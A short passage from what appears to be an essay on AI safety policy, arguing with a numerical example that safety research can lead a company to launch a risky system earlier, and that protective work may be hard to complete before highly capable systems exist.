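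Safety research can even bring a risky launch forward. Suppose a company will launch once the risk of catastrophe falls to 19 per cent, but society would do better to wait until it falls to 1 per cent. Research that cuts the risk from 25 to 18 per cent could prompt the company to launch, even though waiting would still be better for society. In that case, safety research needs to come with some restraint on launching.

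The order may also be hard to change. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from a highly capable system, they cannot finish the protective work before someone builds one. This is less of a problem for medicine, because researchers can study ageing without superintelligence. Competition would also speed up medical research, because companies can sell the treatments.
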